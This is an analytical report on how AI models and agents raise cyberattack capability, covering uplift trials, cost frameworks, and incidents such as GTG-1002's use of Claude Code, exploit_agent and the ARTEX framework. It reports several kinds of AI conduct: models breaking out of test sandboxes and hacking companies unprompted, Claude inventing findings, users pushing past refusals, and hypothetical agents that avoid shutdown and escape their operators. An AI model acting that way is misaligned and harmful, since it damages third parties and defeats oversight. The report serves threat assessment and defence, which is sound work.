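Researchers also need to assign AI access at random. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. However, the teams chose whether to use AI agents, and those willing to set them up may already have been more skilled or more determined.

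### RAND's trial

RAND, an American research institute, ran a randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half worked without AI, and half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security.

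The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The table shows the estimated benefits of AI for the people who did better.

| Estimated benefit of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

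Aguirre and colleagues found that the completion estimates were generally not statistically significant at any skill level, so chance could plausibly explain them. The easiest chain was one of the three full chains, so the 18-point gain isn't a separate, firmer result. The differences in speed were not significant either. They are also based only on people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, for example, the figure of 2.2 would understate the time saved.

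A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect. In a hypothetical trial, 20 of 40 novices finish an attack chain with AI, and 13 of 40 finish without it. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about −4 to 39 points. A trial would need about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. RAND's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, counting all skill levels.

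AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes a similar effect in a case study of novices learning through capture-the-flag challenges. An agentic offensive framework made it easier to get started by providing an overview, structure and guidance, but it also raised problems of trust and dependency.

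Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much models with safeguards helped people, and the same models without safeguards might have helped more.

### Counting steps as well as completed attacks

If a novice gets through three steps of a five-step attack with AI and two without it, a study that counts only completed attacks will record no difference. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, counted steps instead. "Script kiddies" are low-skilled attackers who rely on code that other people wrote. The study's 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code from mid-2025 language models and some with only the internet.

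People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71, and did better on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis estimated the chance that a person with AI would outperform a person without it, where 0.5 means no difference. The estimate was 0.59, but the interval ran from 0.46 to 0.72, so this result wasn't statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to having only eight tasks.

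Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits RAND's larger estimates for novices, but some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway. Together, the two studies make it likely that the chatbots of 2025 gave novices some help, but usually not enough to carry out a whole attack.

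### The same challenges without the participants

In June 2026, RAND published a companion study with a very different result. The researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

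RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. This is an inference, because no novices took part in the second study. The researchers knew what a successful run looked like and could tell when the agent was stuck. A novice might accept a false report of success or give up during installation, though chatbots can help with that.

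One model also used progress that another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. Reusing that progress also means that not every run tested what an agent could do from scratch.

### Why both results can hold

The first study tested whether a chatbot makes a person better at attacking, while the second tested whether an agent can do the person's job. The second study also used newer models.

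| | Person with a chatbot | Agent doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Little clear uplift | RAND did not test this |
| Models of early 2026 | RAND did not test this | Solved every challenge |

Without the two missing results, nobody can say how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting software do the work. As a rough guide, the length of attack tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every five months, so it would slightly more than double in half a year. That could let models solve some additional challenges, but the jump from almost no successes on the harder chains to success on all of them suggests that letting software do the work mattered too.

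Research in biology supports the same conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices failed to get the best from the models, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers. An agent that acts on its own results leaves fewer opportunities for such errors.

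If an agent does nearly all the work, a person's skill matters less. Suppose a novice succeeds at an attack 5% of the time without AI, an expert succeeds 70% of the time, and an agent succeeds 80% of the time whoever starts it. The agent raises the novice's chance of success by 75 percentage points and the expert's by only 10. With a chatbot, the outcome still depends heavily on what the person understands and does next.

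Skill probably still helps an attacker who uses agents. SC Media reports tests in which agents did worse when they had to choose where to look across a large set of systems. They jumped between targets without examining any closely, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as when a person had pointed them to the right place. An expert who knows where to look could get more from the same agent.

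### Measuring the cost of an attack

Uplift can also mean making an attack easier or less expensive for someone who could already carry it out. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to study this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is a sudden fall in the cost of stages that were once too difficult or expensive for most attackers. They count time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack on many targets as costs.

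Economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers proposed similarly tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. They chose the attacks using expert advice, past incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They referred to seven types of attack chain but listed six, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then divided each attack into seven phases, from researching the target to achieving the final goal, and looked for bottlenecks, the phases attackers find hardest.

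Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 200 hours: 20 to research the target, 150 to find a flaw and write an exploit, and 30 to move through the network. If AI halves the research time, the attack still takes 190 hours. If it instead halves the time needed for the exploit, the total falls to 125. Faster research doesn't change the outcome for a novice who can't write the exploit.

The researchers built 50 challenges around such bottlenecks and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them, allowing it at most 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 12 challenges at least once and succeeded in 16% of all attempts. By their count, it solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones.

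| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---:|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did best at avoiding detection partly because those tasks needed fewer exact commands in a row. On other tasks, it often made small errors in commands or kept trying variations of a generic approach. They concluded that it couldn't carry out a whole attack or help much with a high-impact one, and that AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

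Turning these success rates into costs takes more assumptions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company did this for at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of that phase AI might automate. With so few experts, the estimates could be very wrong, but they show which phases would matter most if AI improved.

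### How quickly the results changed

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Two of its solutions used unintended shortcuts, though Google DeepMind's experts judged that it could probably have solved both challenges as intended. It failed all 13 challenges in a new set simulating whole attacks. The company concluded that the model had crossed its early-warning threshold but not the level at which it would expect severe additional harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had the same status, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

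The company counted a challenge as solved if any one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, a model that succeeds only 1% of the time has an 87% chance of solving a challenge at least once. This scoring method is a reasonable way to look for a dangerous ability, but it gives little information about reliability or cost.

In 2026, agents completed whole attacks on AISI's ranges, so the failure on all 13 simulated attacks no longer describes the best models. Evaluators can now report how many tokens and dollars a complete attack uses, as RAND and AISI have done. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) point out in *Beyond Success Rate* that tests of security agents commonly allow generous budgets and measure peak ability. The computing bill also leaves out other things an attacker spends, such as time choosing a victim and any money used to hide their identity.

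### From a trial to a real attacker

In a trial, researchers choose the targets and every participant has already agreed to try, so the results can't show how many people would want to attack a real organisation or would accept the risk of prison. RAND's onboarding result suggests that AI could encourage some people who would otherwise have stopped early to continue, but it can't show how many more people would start.

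In practice, AI coding assistants have mostly helped criminals who were already skilled, because the tools still take knowledge to use well, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Most cybercrime already relies on automated tools and ready-made material, so a novice who can buy these may gain less from AI than one who would have to write everything. The Edinburgh finding concerns coding assistants, however. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a case in which agents did the work for an inexperienced attacker.

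The length of a trial can also affect how much uplift it measures. RAND's participants had eight hours, but a determined attacker can work for months, learning from mistakes and switching to a new model when one comes out. People without AI also learn over that time, so uplift measured in one day could be higher or lower than uplift over three months. If both groups eventually succeed, the main benefit of AI is the time it saves.

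A live target can also react, but RAND's challenges had no active defenders, so participants lost little by making an easily detected mistake. On a monitored network, the same mistake could end the attack and leave evidence for the police. Novices may be particularly likely to make such mistakes, or to miss the ones their agents make, so AI could help them less against a defended company than in a trial. Tests with active defenders would help measure this, although the results would depend on how skilled those defenders were.

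## What have real attacks shown?

Evidence of how attackers use AI in real attacks comes from companies that run AI models, security firms that investigate break-ins, and governments that hear from victims. Trials and cyber ranges can't provide it because they only involve networks whose owners agreed to a test. Accounts of real attacks usually describe the AI's part in more detail than the harm that followed.

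### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack.

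*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), describes how the attackers divided the work between people and an AI agent. People set the overall direction. The agent scanned the targets, broke in through a public web server, collected login keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It chose what to probe next without waiting for instructions and adapted to unfamiliar systems. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, but a person directed the final step of copying them out. The victims included government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries.

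The share of the work that an AI agent does is a poor measure of how much an attack depends on people. If an agent takes 495 actions in an attack and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done 99% of the work by count, but the attack may still have needed all five decisions.

Anthropic also noted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, as people had to in laboratory tests of agents.

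Some security researchers doubted the report because Anthropic published no technical evidence that other defenders could compare with their own records. This is a serious problem, since no outsider could confirm the 80% to 90% figure. Other researchers noted that few of the attacks had succeeded and that attackers had used automated tools for decades. The comparison with older tools is less convincing, because this agent selected many of the steps itself, while a toolkit such as Metasploit runs what a person selects.

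### What banned users wanted from Claude

GTG-1002 was unusual among the attackers that Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK techniques.

| What the user wanted help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
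| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing things for an attack, such as malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, a skill that agents later clearly showed on AISI's Zero Energy range.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. The 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring method, because counting potential harm tends to raise the score of someone already inside a network.

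Among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They see this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out riskier operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but their sample can't establish that because it includes only banned accounts with enough recorded detail to analyse. A ban also doesn't show that the user broke into anything.

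GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The researchers attribute its score to how the agent linked techniques on live networks. ATT&CK has no entry for choosing the next step, so a security team that only counts techniques could mistake such a group for an ordinary one.

### Google's reports from April to September 2026

Google has a wider view of attacks than most AI developers because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. In April 2026, Google's Sandra Joyce said that attackers were using AI to increase the scale, speed and sophistication of their work. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google had not yet widely observed mass attacks run entirely by AI agents.

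In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular tool for managing computer systems, and it let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before it began, so there is no known harm.

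The evidence for AI's role came from the exploit's code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes textbook-style explanations in the code and a severity rating that the model had apparently invented. The analysts had high confidence that AI helped find and exploit the flaw, and did not think the criminals had used Google's model, Gemini. These traces are reasonable evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but they can't show how much a person contributed to finding the flaw.

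The May report also covered two uses of AI during live operations. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform and check which were real. Google did not report that the group got in. Separately, Android malware called PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which replied with the next place to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware and found no apps containing it in its app store.

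By September, Google had seen a case in which agents did far more. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource, then to plan, build and run a campaign that stole login details on a large scale, all in less than six hours. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that people still directed the agents in the cases Google had seen, and that the company had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had also reported no known attacks of this kind.

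### The first attack without a human?

Google changed its position on 16 November 2026 in a threat report subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran with no human in the loop at any stage.

The evidence came from a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, which connected several agents to both commercial and locally run models. When the maker of a widely used web application released a patch, the system compared the old and new code to infer which flaw had been fixed, then wrote an exploit for it and ran it. The system relied on owners being slow to install updates, so it needed no zero-days.

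The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that the operator's files included a comment describing the system as a "pilot", so it may have been an early trial.

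Google's own wording, which both Otto and Markovic quote, is narrower than the headline. Google claims full automation of discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not of the steps after the break-in, such as finding valuable data and copying it out. The server had ordinary scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, but the published evidence doesn't establish whether the agents or a person used them to steal the data. Google's findings are strong evidence of automated initial access, but weaker evidence that software completed a whole attack path.

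Other figures in the report are harder to connect to AI. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. AI may have helped attackers find more flaws, but defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks can succeed.

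### What counts as fully automated?

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called an earlier campaign autonomous, but the harm it could confirm came from exploitation that the attacker carried out by hand. The attacker, who spoke Chinese, controlled an agent through a messaging app. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model. It searched for targets and their weaknesses, gathered exploit tools and launched attacks without human intervention.

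In the summer of 2026, AI companies' own models broke into systems without being asked to, which makes the label even harder to apply. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traces Google's incidents to the same kinds of faults in test environments that had caused trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In another incident, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had chosen these companies as victims, so in one sense people were less involved than in the exploit_agent case, and Google's claim to a first makes sense only for attacks that someone intended.

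Whether exploit_agent qualifies depends on the standard. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues require software to pursue a goal with no human help and no predefined sequence. The system apparently ran without human help, but its builder seems to have fixed the order of its main stages: compare the code, infer the flaw, write the exploit and run it. The models used judgement within each stage. Mayoral-Vilches would count the operator as in the loop if they could veto the result.

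Victims would notice little difference between attacks that meet these different standards. Someone had to build exploit_agent, pay for its models, and probably decide what kinds of websites it should attack. But once it was running, attacking another website may have taken almost none of that person's time. GTG-1002's operators had to return to each attack to make decisions, which would have limited how many they could run at once.

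### The spread of ARTEX

Most attackers don't need to build their own system. ARTEX, for example, is an agentic offensive framework that its developer released for authorised security testing. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the framework's agents turn it into actions and carry them out using another company's language model.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates ARTEX's release to July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August. July is more likely, because the FBI says the project gathered between 1,500 and 2,000 endorsements from users of a code-sharing site within ten weeks, and the developer withdrew it from that site on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July. The FBI dates the first known abuse to August, so attackers began using ARTEX within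 weeks of its release.

#### South Korea and Japan

The best-documented harm was in South Korea. Attackers broke into several financial institutions between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found some of the attackers' infrastructure and described the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The FBI later said the attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people and that the attackers wanted money.

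CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, but could not confirm this, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*. An attacker who speaks Chinese and uses a Chinese tool does not necessarily work for the Chinese government.

Greig reports that attacks linked to ARTEX also hit Japanese financial institutions and caused a national scandal there. Greig doesn't say how many institutions the attackers entered or what they took, so the harm in Japan is harder to judge than in South Korea.

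#### Espionage and the ConnectWise attack

Spies have used the framework as well. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to paid AI models. The attackers then used the stolen access to run their agents at the account holders' expense, and those agents searched for more keys.

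Microsoft linked ARTEX and Chinese state-backed attackers to a break-in that affected customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Many firms may depend on a single supplier like this, so an attacker who breaks into it can try to reach them all.

The scale of this attack is uncertain. In its notice of 13 November, the FBI said the compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. Six days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a copy of the notice in which the same passage refers to attempted sign-ins. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the later wording does not establish that the attackers got into any of those environments. Articles based on the first version may greatly overstate the harm.

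#### How quickly and how well ARTEX worked

The FBI reported that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to complete Zero Energy, even though it was probably a stronger model than most of those used with ARTEX. The difference reflects the targets more than the models. AISI had hardened its range, whereas ARTEX did best on systems that companies tend to neglect, such as old services and websites for suppliers. Privileged access is also only part of a full attack.

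ARTEX did not always succeed inside a network. The FBI recorded attempts to reach the servers that manage a company's accounts, but security software on the machines blocked these attempts. The framework also produces a lot of traffic that can set off alarms, although a fast attack may be over before anyone responds.

#### Attempts to count the attackers

ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, because copies and a commercial version remained available. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 1,465 machines with ARTEX control panels visible to anyone online. The FBI soon afterwards cited more than 1,600. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a much larger total of 8,427 panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal.

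The larger number doesn't necessarily mean that use of ARTEX grew fivefold in a few weeks. It covers almost six months of data and counts internet addresses, so an installation that moved between addresses could appear more than once. It also includes panels that may since have gone offline. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that researchers and authorised testers run some of the installations. However, none of the counts includes installations hidden behind a firewall.

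### From one framework to many

On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning to cover other frameworks. It said attackers had been running largely automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the kind of agents that other organisations call AI, not machines more capable than any human.

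According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise these attacks. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents had occurred, so its notice is better evidence that the practice has spread than of how much damage it has done. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at infrastructure organisations.

Google saw the same spread beyond ARTEX. Attackers used a framework called CAIRN against US aerospace organisations, and a tool based on another framework to scan organisations across Asia. Google also found a China-linked group building its own system, probably for espionage.

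The methods in these attacks are mostly old. According to Markovic, Google found that attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that the new frameworks made their attacks faster and larger in scale but less stealthy. Matthews reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, likewise said attackers were mostly targeting known problems that nobody had fixed. Better tests of zero-day discovery may therefore be of little help in understanding the attacks most companies currently face.

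### What the reports miss

An AI company mainly sees what people do with its own models, so Anthropic's study of banned accounts doesn't cover attackers who never used Claude. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations under attackers' control, with DeepSeek's Flash models used most. It attributed their popularity to ability, low cost and a lack of visible safeguards. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, AI companies may have no record of it.

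Security firms have a different blind spot. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and CrowdStrike also learned about the South Korean campaign from the attacker's infrastructure. A more careful attacker might not have left this evidence. The same problem affects the finding that AI-driven attacks are noisy, since noisy attacks are easier to detect. Investigators may have missed some quiet ones or mistaken them for the work of a person.

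Investigators also have to infer an attacker's use of AI from signs such as very fast decisions, unusual comments in code, or quick changes after a failed request. These signs can mislead, because an ordinary script can also act quickly and a criminal can copy code that a model wrote for someone else. Finding the attacker's own server gives much better evidence, because it may contain the framework and a record of its use.

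Attribution to a country is even less certain. In the exploit_agent case, it is based on comments in Russian, and Google did not name a group or state. Someone who wrote part of the files probably knew Russian, but that doesn't establish where the operator lives or whether a government was involved.

Missing cases can make AI look more or less successful than it is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, a true success rate of 10%. If security software catches 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, investigators will see 810 failures and 30 successes, an apparent success rate of about 4%. If they instead learn about attacks mainly from victims, they might see half of the successes and 1% of the failures. That would be 50 successes and nine failures, an apparent success rate of about 85%.

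## How does automation change the risk of misuse?

Successful tests and break-ins don't by themselves tell us how much harm AI will add. It helps to split the harm from misuse into four parts that multiply together:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The attackers would do $2 million of harm a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the annual harm would rise about fivefold, to roughly $10 million.

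### Which parts does the evidence move?

The best-supported change is that one attacker can try more targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a post that attackers with AI can already cut the time they need to study a target and find its weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The operator of exploit_agent, the automated system that Google found, probably spent almost no time on each additional website.

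There is less evidence about the number of attackers. RAND's tests suggest that many more people could now attack, but nobody has counted how many have started because of AI. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI tools will enable a wider range of states and other groups to break into networks. Counts of incidents can't easily confirm this forecast. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, but this could have come from new attackers or from existing ones attacking more often.

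Three weeks earlier, officials had said exploitation was not yet rising in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true. Some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand, and the NCSC says the AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, not new ones.

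Success rates have risen very quickly in laboratory tests such as Zero Energy, but the rate against real networks is unknown. It could even fall as AI improves, because when attempts take less effort, it becomes worth trying targets that will probably resist. An attacker who used to try 10 promising targets and break into two might now try 1,000 and break into 50. That would be 25 times as many victims, even though the success rate would have dropped from 20% to 5%.

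There is least evidence on how automation changes the harm from each successful attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Customer records are worth no more if an agent steals them in an hour instead of a week, but a faster intruder may take more before anyone responds. Many attacks at once could also leave victims waiting for the specialists who help them recover.

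### What does one success cost the attacker?

An AI agent that succeeds more often can make it profitable for criminals to attack victims who were previously unprofitable to attack. Suppose each attempt costs $200 and breaking into a small company brings in $5,000. If 1% of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 100 attempts per success on average, so each success costs $20,000 and loses $15,000. At a 10% success rate, each success costs $2,000 and makes $3,000. The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%.

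Actual computing costs can be lower than $200. Constantin gives $168 for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, and every run succeeded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was less capable, so its cost per success could still be high. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* concludes that price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker.

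The calculation so far covers only the break-in. A criminal also has to turn access into money, for instance by finding a buyer for stolen data or negotiating a ransom and hiding the payment. Suppose that takes $10,000 of work per successful break-in. Each attempt also risks arrest. If the chance of arrest is 1 in 1,000 and the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid it, the risk adds $500 to the cost of every attempt.

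| Costs included | Cost per success at 1% | Cost per success at 10% | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts only | $20,000 | $2,000 | 10 times |
| Attempts and turning access into money | $30,000 | $12,000 | 2.5 times |
| Attempts, turning access into money and risk of arrest | $80,000 | $17,000 | 4.7 times |

An agent that is ten times as successful makes crime cheaper in every row, but the cost falls tenfold only in the first. Cheaper computing matters even less once the attacker counts the risk of arrest. Cutting the computing cost from $200 to $20 lowers the full cost of an attempt from $700 to $520, about a quarter.

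Detection hinders attackers even if the police never find them. The defender may fix the weakness, and other companies may learn to recognise the tool, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* treats better detection as a way to sharply reduce attackers' success. The invented calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is as likely to work as the first.

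### Who gains most?

Low-skill criminals gain the most ability, because an agent can carry out technical steps that they can't. But they may still have no way to sell what they steal, and many will choose easy targets. According to the NCSC post that Martin describes, the tools behind the autumn's attacks gave the typical attacker no new capability but made familiar attacks cheaper and more persistent. This increases the risk to organisations that had escaped attention mainly because there were so many others to attack.

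Organised criminal groups already know how to get paid, so they can convert extra break-ins into harm more easily. Labour limits how much they can do. Suppose a ransomware gang, which locks victims' data and demands payment, can break into 40 companies a year and negotiate with 50. If agents raise break-ins to 400, the gang can still extort only 50 victims unless it hires negotiators, automates the negotiation or sells the remaining access. Even with that limit, it could choose the 50 victims most able to pay. Organised criminals are probably the attackers who can most directly turn better software into more financial damage.

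States already have skilled staff and little fear of arrest. Automation mainly lets them run more operations at once, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. But secrecy matters more to them than to most criminals, and a noisy agent can expose an operation that took months to prepare. States may also keep an advantage even if everyone gets the same software. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that when attackers and defenders can find flaws with comparable tools, the advantage shifts to areas where people still contribute. Its examples include operations against physical equipment and the use of insiders, which intelligence agencies are well placed to attempt.

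An early NCSC assessment of the threat to 2025 predicted that AI's effects would be uneven, and that it would help attackers mainly with researching targets and deceiving people. AI agents have since begun to help with breaking into networks and moving through them, abilities that used to separate skilled attackers from the rest.

### Agents that run whole campaigns

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers what would happen if software could do the work of an entire hacking group. The agents it describes could attack well-defended networks as capably as today's top criminal groups, and continue for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Besides breaking in, they would have to maintain the computers they run on, coordinate many copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid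 being shut down, and adapt as defences changed.

Ee and colleagues argue that states and criminals both want AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks, because these agents reduce the need for skilled labour. The first users would probably be capable states, but as costs fell, weaker states and criminal groups would get them too. A mid-level criminal gang might then have hacking skills that only the best intelligence agencies once had. Organisations such as local utilities and hospitals, which already struggle with basic security, would face many more skilled attacks. Ee and colleagues also warn of two less likely but much worse outcomes: an attack that accidentally affects nuclear command systems, and agents that escape their operators' control and sustain themselves.

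The report's rough guess is that these agents will arrive between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolates from estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months in software engineering and every eight in cyber work. The date depends heavily on that rate. Going from a 20-hour task to a 500-hour one, about three months of full-time work, takes 4.6 doublings. That is about 37 months at eight months per doubling, but only 23 at five months, a more recent estimate for cyberattacks. The extrapolation also assumes that a three-month campaign differs from a 20-hour task only in length. This may be wrong, because over three months the victim can change the network and defenders have more time to notice an early mistake.

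The Zero Energy results suggest that agents can get through good defences, but they don't test the other half of the definition. According to KBY Technologies, AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. There is even less evidence that agents can support themselves. Attackers using the ARTEX framework stole paid access to AI models and used it to look for more, which resembles one of the tactics in the report, but people ran those operations.

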